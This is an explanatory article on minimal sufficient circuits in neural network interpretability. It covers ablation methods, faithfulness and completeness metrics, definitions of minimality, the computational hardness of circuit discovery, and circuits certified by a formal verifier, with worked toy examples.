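# Minimal Feature Sets and Sufficiency in Neural Network Interpretability

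## What it means for a small part of a network to be sufficient

A neural network computes an output from an input by arithmetic, which in a modern language model involves billions of fixed numbers called weights. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain this computation, and one of its standing questions is how much of the network a given prediction needs. Suppose a language model completes a sentence correctly, and still does so after researchers switch off 99% of its parts. The remaining 1% is then *sufficient* for that completion, and a person might be able to understand it. If switching off any more would spoil the result, the remainder is also *minimal*. Both terms depend on what counts as switching off a part and what counts as spoiling the result, which researchers define in different ways.

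### What there is to keep

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of present-day language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*; they change with every input, whereas the weights stay put. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

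$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector (the formula leaves out some rescaling steps). $\text{Attn}_k$ stands for the layer's *attention heads*, which run side by side and carry information from one token position to another. $\text{MLP}_k$, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time through a wide row of *neurons*, units that each output a single number. From the final vector the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. The useful thing about a sum is that one can take out a term and leave the other terms where they are, at least until later layers react to the change.

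An experimenter can keep a subset of the input, of the network's parts, or of the space that the activations occupy. To keep part of the input, the experimenter deletes the other words in a sentence or blanks out the other pixels in an image, then checks whether the network's answer stays the same. To keep part of the network, the experimenter chooses some of its *components*, which can be neurons, attention heads, or the connections between them. A *circuit* is a subset of components, with their connections, that is proposed to carry out a given task. Barez and colleagues describe one of the two main lines of circuit research as a search for minimal sets of components that suffice for a capability.

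The remaining option is a direction in activation space, which can span many components. This may be the natural unit because networks often encode a concept in a combination of many neurons. Researchers find these directions by ranking them by variance (principal components) or by learning a large dictionary of them (sparse autoencoders). "Feature" can mean a word in the prompt, a pixel or a direction inside the model, so it needs a qualifier when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

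### Keeping a set and removing it

*Ablating* a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. In the keep-only test, the experimenter ablates everything outside the chosen set. If the behaviour survives, the set is sufficient. Circuit researchers call this property *faithfulness*. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when the activations outside the circuit are replaced. In the removal test, the experimenter ablates only the chosen set. If the behaviour fails, the set is necessary.

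Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran both tests on one prompt. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, gave the next word "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model retained 95% of that probability when they kept 11 neurons and set all the others to zero, and 20% when they set only those 11 to zero. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient and largely necessary. The tests zeroed only neurons, so this result assumes that the attention heads are intact. Most sufficiency claims similarly depend on whatever the experimenter chose not to ablate.

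A part of a network can be sufficient without being necessary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel and joined by an OR operation at the end. $C_1$ alone is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because $C_2$ produces the same output when $C_1$ is removed. The reverse happens in a chain where one part feeds another, since each part is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

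Real models have both patterns. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Three heads seemed to do the final copying of the name, but ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablation would therefore have suggested that the three heads hardly matter.

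Disrupting a behaviour can require removing far fewer parts than are needed to sustain it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the 20 top-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in four language models, although the circuits sufficient for the same task were often large.

A group of components can also be necessary even when no single member is. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gave language models a few sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" and had them label a new one. It measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (0.69 nats is a factor of two). In a model with four billion parameters, ablating any single head lowered this difference by at most 0.14 nats. Ablating a group of twenty heads lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating random heads from the same layers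 barely changed it.

Necessity and sufficiency can both be matters of degree. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) rates one circuit for grammatical agreement as 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The entire set of components under study was only 88% sufficient, so the circuit's 83% looks better than it would if the full set had reached 100%.

Redundancy led Wang and colleagues to a further requirement. They wanted an account of the OR model to include both $C_1$ and $C_2$, since the model uses both, and the keep-only test is satisfied with either. Their *completeness* criterion therefore demands that circuit and model stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, the difference

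$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $M$ is the full model and $F$ the average logit difference. Take $C = C_1$ and $K = C_1$: the circuit is now empty and fails, the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds, and the large difference exposes the omission. Checking every subset is rarely possible. A circuit of 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, as *Circuit Condensation* points out, and one of 400 connections has $2^{400}$, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample.

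The completeness criterion has some counterintuitive consequences. In the post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván noted that when $K$ is empty, the criterion reduces to the keep-only test, so an unfaithful circuit can never count as complete. They also constructed a case in which removing a node makes an incomplete circuit complete.

Other authors use "completeness" to mean necessity, which is tested by removing the circuit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) defines it as the performance left after removal, as do Korznikov and colleagues, for whom 0 is the ideal value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also equates completeness with necessity, but 1 is the best score there, and circuits whose removal cut the model's accuracy to 0.44% have a completeness of 0.998. This sense and the earlier one are the common ones, but there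 are others. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a "completeness test" replaces everything *outside* the explanation, which makes it a keep-only test. A completeness figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its definition.

### What goes in place of a removed part

When a component is removed from a network, its activation has to be replaced with some value, because the later layers still need an input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual choices for this value. Here $A(x)$ denotes the component's activation on the input $x$.

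- Zero ablation puts in 0.
- Mean ablation puts in the average of $A$ over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in $A(x')$, the activation from another input $x'$ drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation also takes the activation from another input, but a matched one: the same sentence with different names, say.
- Optimal ablation puts in the constant $a^*$ that minimises the expected loss, meaning the one that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. Li and Janson fit it by gradient descent.

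Zero is the simplest replacement for a component's output and in some ways the worst. As Wang and colleagues point out, zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset. Replacing the output with its mean preserves that offset, along with anything else that is constant across the inputs used to compute the mean. If every sentence in the set calls for a name, a head's mean output still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. The choice of replacement value therefore affects what the circuit must be sufficient for. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides on a name at all, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given.

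Ablation can hurt performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later computation needed. This is the intended effect, and only it provides evidence about the component. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which may resemble the activation for a different input, or may be so inconsistent with the rest of the network that later layers end up in a state that never occurred in training.

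The fitted constant $a^*$ minimizes spoofing. If a replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. No replacement that is independent of the input therefore does less damage than $a^*$. This guarantee does not cover counterfactual activations, because a matched sentence shares most of its words with the original and may leak useful information about it. The choice of replacement can determine the result. With averages over ordinary text as replacements, the 67 heads that Gao and Gao had singled out did no better than random heads or no heads at all.

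### Scoring a kept subset

To put a number on sufficiency one needs a scale, and the usual scale runs from the fully ablated model to the intact one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, use the formula

$$\text{recovery}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is usually the logit difference, $m(C)$ its value with only $C$ kept, $m(\varnothing)$ its value with nothing kept, and $m(M)$ its value in the intact model. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5, and the kept subset 3.3. Recovery is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. The subset closes four fifths of the gap.

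Some papers leave out the subtraction and report $m(C)/m(M)$, which is 0.825 here. On that scale, an empty circuit would score 0.125. Wang and colleagues report 87% for their circuit, also without the subtraction.

The score can exceed 1 because some components lower the right answer's score, so a subset that leaves them out may do better than the whole model. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small. Gao and Gao found about two dozen, which work against the most recent label in the prompt. Ablating them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. When they kept an enlarged set of 189 heads and ablated the others at the position where the answer appears, the kept heads outscored the intact model.

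A score of 1.3 is fine if the goal is to find the parts that help with the task, but it is an error of 0.3 if the goal is to reproduce the model's behavior, including its uncertainty. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps the score at 1, which stops scores above 1 from inflating the total but also makes them look like perfect matches.

An average can also mask errors on individual prompts. Suppose a model scores 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit scores 2 on one and 6 on the other. The circuit's mean is 4, so its recovery is a perfect 1 (with an empty-circuit score of 0), even though it is off by half on each prompt. When Miller and colleagues rescored the GPT-2 circuit prompt by prompt, they found that scores varied widely around a respectable average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

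They also found that it matters whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. If the model scores 1 and 7 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 6, dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 100%, whereas averaging the two ratios, 200% and 86%, gives 143%. When the model barely prefers the right answer on a prompt, the denominator is tiny and that prompt's ratio can dominate the average. Reporting the typical size of the error on individual prompts prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and Miller and colleagues ask for the worst case as well as the average.

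### Minimal relative to what?

Each recovery score describes only one subset of parts. To see how few parts are sufficient, researchers rank them by importance, keep progressively more of them, and plot recovery against the number kept. The curve starts at 0 with no parts kept and ends at 1 with all of them kept. It may not rise steadily in between, and it can exceed 1 and then fall back as parts that oppose the right answer are added.

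Mueller and colleagues measure recovery at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve by two areas. The area under the curve is large if small subsets perform well. The area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1 is small if subsets of every size behave like the model. Recovery above 1 makes this second area larger, as does recovery below 1, so overshooting counts as a fault.

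A high point on the left of such a curve shows that a small set is sufficient. A slow climb is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be spread over many parts or the ranking may be poor. In either case, the curve gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

To read a "minimal" set off the curve, we have to choose a tolerance. The subset in the example above has a recovery of 0.8, so it passes at a threshold of 0.75 but fails at 0.9. We also have to choose a task (a particular collection of prompts), a replacement value and, less obviously, a unit of analysis.

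Niels and Iván give a toy example in which node A does the task perfectly, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. Zero-ablating either constant node alone makes the sum wrong, so all three nodes look indispensable when checked one at a time. If the analyst instead treats the two constants as a single node, without changing the computation, that node always outputs 0, so it can be removed and A is sufficient.

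Circuit sizes measured in different units, such as nodes and connections, are not directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues convert them to a common unit by counting each kept node as all of its outgoing connections, which makes circuits of whole nodes look large next to circuits of individual connections.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines minimality relative to a chosen rule for which circuits count as faithful. It gives four definitions of increasing strength. The weakest requires a faithful circuit to have at least one part it needs to remain faithful, and the strongest requires that no other faithful circuit be smaller.

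## Proofs about minimal circuits and the cost of finding them

Once an analyst has fixed the task, the replacement value, the unit of analysis and the tolerance, every circuit either passes the faithfulness test or fails it. The four definitions of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* are then, from weakest to strongest:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit passes, and contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail.
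- A *locally minimal* circuit passes, and the removal of any single part makes it fail.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit passes, and nothing smaller inside it passes, so removing a group of parts doesn't work either.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit passes, and no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer parts (though others may tie with it).

A toy network with six nodes separates these. It has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines its nodes by exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The nodes are

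$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

and the output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus v_6$. Any value XORed with itself vanishes, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. A removed node contributes 0. A circuit passes only if it outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

The circuit $\{v_1\}$ passes with a single node, so it is cardinally minimal. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and also passes. Neither of its nodes passes alone, so it is subset-minimal, although it has twice as many nodes as $\{v_1\}$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if any one node is removed, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $\{v_1\}$, which passes. It is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

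The paper gives $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, on the grounds that only $v_1$ is essential. By the definitions above, this set is also locally minimal, since removing $v_2$ leaves $v_3$ uncancelled, and the same goes for $v_4$ and $v_5$. A circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal has to include the idle node $v_6$. For example, $\{v_1, v_6\}$ fails without $v_1$ and doesn't change without $v_6$.

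Of the network's 64 subsets of nodes, 16 pass. All 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is cardinally minimal. The 16 include the entire network, so being quasi-minimal alone puts almost no limit on a circuit's size.

### Deleting parts one at a time

The obvious way to shrink a circuit is greedy deletion, which starts with the full network and goes through its parts once, in some order. Each part is removed, then put back only if what remains fails a faithfulness check. A network of $n$ parts therefore needs $n$ checks.

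In the toy network, greedy deletion removes only $v_6$, whatever order it tries the nodes in. Every other single removal changes what the circuit computes, so the procedure ends with five nodes, although one would be enough. It is formally guaranteed only to hold a quasi-minimal circuit at some point during its run. A single pass never retries a part it has put back, even though that part may become removable once others are gone.

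An exhaustive variant returns a locally minimal circuit, meaning one that fails if any single part is removed. It repeats the pass until a whole pass removes nothing. In the worst case, each pass removes only one part, and the number of checks grows to $n + (n-1) + \cdots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$.

Binary search takes much less computation. It looks for how many parts can be removed at once from the start of the ordered list. The circuit passes with nothing removed and is assumed to fail with everything removed, so the procedure begins by removing the first half of the list. If the remainder passes, it tries removing more parts, and if not, fewer. It keeps track of one number of removed parts that passes and a larger number that fails, and it stops when the two differ by one. The part that makes the difference is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit passes with it and fails without it.

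| Procedure | Checks for $n$ parts | Checks for 1,000 parts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 10 | a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Greedy deletion, one pass | $n$ | 1,000 | a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Greedy deletion, repeated | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 500,500 | a locally minimal circuit |

A stronger guarantee doesn't always mean a smaller circuit. Binary search returns all six nodes of the toy network if it goes from $v_1$ to $v_6$, but if it goes from $v_6$ to $v_1$, it returns $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ after two checks. That circuit is smaller than any that greedy deletion can reach. Binary search finds it by removing $v_4$ and $v_5$ in one step, so the circuit never has to pass a check with only one of them.

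Cancelling pairs can make greedy deletion arbitrarily wasteful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* constructs a network that computes

$$f(x) = x + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(p_i(x) - q_i(x)\big)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, where every $p_i$ and $q_i$ is the same function, ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. The pairs cancel, so the unit that outputs $x$ is enough. But removing one member of a pair leaves the other behind and spoils the sum. Greedy deletion, repeated or not, keeps all $2m + 1$ units, for any $m$. The constant nodes −1 and +1 in Niels and Iván's example form a pair of this kind.

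### Tests that more parts cannot break

In all these examples, a circuit fails the faithfulness test after losing one part and passes again after losing another. This can't happen if the test is *monotone*, meaning that whenever a circuit passes, every circuit that contains it also passes.

With a monotone test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it ended at $C$, and some smaller circuit $C'$ inside $C$ also passed. Let $c$ be a part of $C$ that is not in $C'$. Greedy deletion kept $c$, so the circuit that remained when it tried removing $c$ must have failed the test. But that circuit contained all of $C'$, because the procedure only removes parts and $C'$ survived to the end, so a monotone test would have passed it, a contradiction. A second pass would remove nothing more, because if removing a part makes a larger circuit fail, removing it from a smaller circuit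 inside that one makes the smaller circuit fail too.

Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotone. In the toy network, $\{v_1\}$ passes but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails. In language models, monotonicity fails because some components lower the right answer's score, like the two heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Suppose a test requires a recovery score between 0.9 and 1.1. A circuit that scores 0.95 passes, but it fails after we add a head that lowers its score to 0.85.

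*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a stricter kind of test is monotone under certain conditions. The test uses a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs on which the circuit must match the model, and a second region $\mathcal{Z}'$ that supplies the replacement values. A circuit passes if

$$\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ and for every set of values $\alpha$ that the removed parts $\overline{C}$ take on some input in $\mathcal{Z}'$. Here $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ the circuit and $\delta$ the tolerance. The circuit therefore has to survive the worst replacement as well as the average one.

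Under the theorem's conditions, adding a part to the circuit can't make the test's worst case worse, because the test then covers fewer possibilities. Before, the part could take any value that inputs in $\mathcal{Z}'$ produce, but now it takes only the value that the network computes for it, which the conditions ensure is one of those values.

The first condition is that the region $\mathcal{Z}$ lies inside $\mathcal{Z}'$, which an experimenter can arrange. The second is that if one part takes its value from one input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ and another part takes its value from a different input in $\mathcal{Z}'$, some single input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ produces both values together. The second condition is strong because neurons that depend on the same pixels rarely vary independently.

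### Finding the smallest circuit from what breaks the model

Under monotonicity, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit, which may still be larger than the smallest one. Checking every subset would find the smallest circuit but takes $2^n$ checks for $n$ parts. A shortcut is to start from the groups of parts that can't all be removed without breaking the model's behavior.

A *blocking set* is a group of parts whose removal makes the full model fail the test. If the test is monotone, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one part from every blocking set. A circuit that contains no part of some blocking set $B$ lies within the model minus $B$, which fails, so by monotonicity the circuit fails too. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the parts outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them.

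A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets. Likewise, the smallest blocking set is the smallest hitting set of the faithful circuits.

Take a model with parts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in which a circuit passes if it contains $a$ and at least two of the other three. The search goes by size:

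1. Remove each part alone. Only the loss of $a$ breaks the model, so $\{a\}$ is a blocking set. The smallest set that hits it is $\{a\}$, which fails as a circuit. The smallest faithful circuit has at least one part.
2. Remove pairs, skipping those that contain $a$, since they are sure to fail. The pairs $\{b,c\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ all turn out to be blocking sets. The smallest sets that hit these three and $\{a\}$ have three members, for example $\{a,b,c\}$, which passes. No faithful circuit can be smaller.

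This took nine checks, compared with 16 for trying every subset. If the search stops early, the size of the current minimum hitting set is still a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Greedy deletion gives an upper limit, and if the two limits are equal, the greedy circuit is as small as possible. Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in general, though existing solvers can often do it in practice.

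All of this depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the full model, so each node would count as a blocking set on its own. The hitting set would then contain all five nodes, giving a lower limit of 5, which is wrong because $\{v_1\}$ passes.

### How hard the search is in general

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that for many versions of the problem, there is almost certainly no algorithm that quickly finds small sufficient circuits when the test isn't monotone. They consider multilayer perceptrons, treat each neuron as a separate part, and mostly require the circuit to agree exactly with the model.

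The basic question is whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input, with all other neurons removed. This problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed circuit, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) would also solve many famous problems for which no such algorithm is known.

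The proof converts one of those problems into a search for a circuit. A *clique* is a group of points in a graph in which every two points share an edge, and finding a clique of $k$ points is NP-complete. From any graph, the proof builds a network with an input neuron, a neuron for every point, a neuron for every edge, and an output neuron. An edge neuron fires only if the neurons for both its endpoints fire. A clique of $k$ points has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, and the output neuron fires only if at least that many edge neurons fire. The circuit may contain at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons, which for $k = 3$ is eight (three edge neurons, three point neurons, the input and the output). Three point neurons can activate three edge neurons only if the points form a triangle, so a circuit within the limit exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle.

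That network has four layers, one input, one output, and only 0 and 1 as weights. The problem therefore remains hard even when networks are shallow and their weights are simple. It also remains hard when the circuit sought is very small. Trying every set of ten neurons in a network of 10,000 would mean checking about $10^{33}$ sets. The exponent grows with the size of the circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth (W[1]-hardness).

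Even approximating the smallest circuit is hard. Under similar conjectures, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't help, in any of the three senses of "occasionally" that the paper considers. The percentage result alone doesn't rule out an algorithm that always stays within, say, twice the smallest size.

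The problem is harder still when the circuit must match the model on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because one has to rule out a disagreement on any input. This version is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP. One can efficiently translate the single-input question into a form that good general-purpose solvers for NP-complete problems accept, but no such translation is available for the all-inputs question.

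| Question | One given input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit within a size limit? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is there one that is also subset-minimal? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
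| Is there a small set whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a "no" answer is easy to verify, and #P is the corresponding class for counting problems. The set that overlaps every sufficient circuit is the same as a blocking set.

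A few questions remain tractable. One can find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input with the binary search described above. The same idea works for *patching*, which means finding neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's output on a list of other inputs. One can also easily list the neurons that respond above some threshold to every input in one collection and below it to every input in another, because this only requires running the network and reading off activations. The question about losing neurons from $H$ is manageable if $H$ is small, and it is manageable for all possible inputs if the number of input neurons is also small.

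Quasi-minimality gives almost no control over a circuit's size, but it allows an efficient algorithm and guarantees one neuron known to matter. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of methods for language models that delete one component at a time. Such methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look impressive and still contain many parts that do nothing. The gap between one input and all inputs may also explain why circuits that match a model on a test set may fail elsewhere.

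These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every network. But a network built to encode a clique problem is not typical, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their theorems also cover only perceptrons. Transformers contain perceptron layers, so the results are relevant to searching for individual neurons there, but less relevant to searching among a few hundred attention heads.

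### Circuits certified by a verifier

Checking a circuit on a few samples does not prove how it behaves on the inputs between them. A *neural network verifier* can sometimes provide such a proof. It takes a network, a continuous region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. It computes upper and lower bounds on the neurons' outputs and, if these are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

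*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a verifier called α,β-CROWN to circuits in four small vision networks. Three classify photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The circuits are made up of neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) in the other three.

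The experiment ran one greedy pass with two versions of the faithfulness test, setting removed parts to zero in both. The sampling version compared the circuit and the model on three test images, which came from the same class in the three classification tasks. The certified version required them to agree on every image that can be made from one of those three by changing each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. To make this a question about one network, the model and the circuit were joined at the input, and the verifier bounded the difference between their outputs. The allowed difference in the correct class's logit was 2 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 on GTSRB. For TaxiNet's single output it was 0.92, about the size of that model's typical error.

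Each figure below is an average over about a hundred circuits.

| Network | Parts | $\epsilon$ | Size, sampling | Sampled circuits that passed the certified test | Size, certified | Seconds, sampling | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
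| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

All the certified circuits pass by construction, because the procedure removes a part only if the remaining circuit passes verification. The experiment found that most sampled circuits fail on images almost identical to the ones used to find them, and that one to three extra parts on average are enough to fix this. Finding a certified circuit takes minutes to most of an hour, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one. A failure means that some nearby image makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance, which need not change the predicted class. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

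Certified circuits grow quickly with $\epsilon$. On MNIST, they average 14.5 of the 34 neurons at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and 28.8 at 0.05, where no sampled circuit passes. On TaxiNet at 0.01, they average 7.9 of the 8 filters. Their size also depends on the output condition. Certified MNIST circuits average 12.0 neurons if they only have to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 if no logit may move by more than 4.

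These certified circuits have a strong guarantee of faithfulness but only a weak guarantee of minimality, because greedy deletion with zero ablation isn't monotone. They also aren't especially small, containing 27% of the network's parts on CIFAR-10, 47% on MNIST, 62% on GTSRB and 85% on TaxiNet.

A second experiment kept the image fixed and varied the replacement values for the removed parts. These values were the parts' activations on any image within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the circuit's output had to stay within the tolerance for all of them. The experiment then applied the same test to circuits found with zero or mean ablation.

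| Network | Zero ablation: size, passed | Mean ablation: size, passed | Certified size | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 |

For CIFAR-10, the verifier left 31% of the checks on the zero- and mean-ablation circuits undecided, and the pass rates exclude those checks. The circuits retain nine tenths of the network, probably because the tolerance was a strict 0.1.

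This second test is problematic as a test of sufficiency because the replacements come from barely altered copies of the same image, so they still carry most of the information that ablation is meant to remove. If the copy were identical, the removed parts would keep their original activations, and any circuit, even an empty one, would reproduce the model perfectly. The test measures how much the output can change when the removed parts change slightly. Accordingly, the certified circuits on MNIST shrink from 23.2 neurons at $\epsilon = 0.05$ to 11.3 at 0.005.

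The same problem affects the experiment on minimality. It combined both tests on the MNIST network, with 50 single images, $\epsilon = 0.01$ for the inputs and 0.012 for the replacements, and searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 such groups, so each image took up to several thousand verifier calls. No circuit was smaller than its hitting-set lower bound, as the theory predicts. Some greedy circuits matched the bound, and the verifier confirmed that some hitting sets were themselves faithful circuits, which makes them provably the smallest possible for that test. Binary search was fastest but found larger circuits. The paper excludes one run in which the test passed with no neurons kept.

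So provably minimal circuits exist for a network of 34 neurons, one image at a time, with replacements from nearly the same image. No one has shown whether a certified circuit can cover a whole task, such as recognising any photograph of a bird, rather than three photographs and slight variations of them. Nor has anyone shown whether certified circuits would be a small fraction of a large network. None of this work involves language. Verifiers now handle some image networks with millions of weights, but transformers are still a major challenge. Text adds another difficulty, because changing every number in the input by 0.01 doesn't correspond to any change in the words.

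For larger models there is a proof of a different kind, which needs no verifier. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples in the dataset used to find it. They delete examples at random, run any circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as out if the method leaves it out that often. On the remaining components the procedure abstains. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each example, the certified decisions stay the same, with high statistical confidence, under any

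$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, for instance, $r$ is 5.

This guarantee covers stability but not faithfulness, since a method that returned the same arbitrary neurons for every dataset would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore separately measure how well the circuits work on their own in image networks and GPT-2 small. On images unlike those used for the search, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy.

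## Why a minimal sufficient set need not be unique

Even cardinal minimality, the strongest of the four definitions, allows ties for the smallest circuit. A tie can arise whenever a network does the same job twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through about the smallest possible case. (Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans suggested that a dead salmon was responding to photographs of people.)

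The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if at least one of the two is 1, so the network outputs $X$. An ablated node contributes 0. If we keep only $A$ or only $B$, the output is still $X$. If we keep neither, the output is always 0, which is wrong when $X$ is 1. So three of the four possible circuits are perfectly faithful, and $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie for the smallest.

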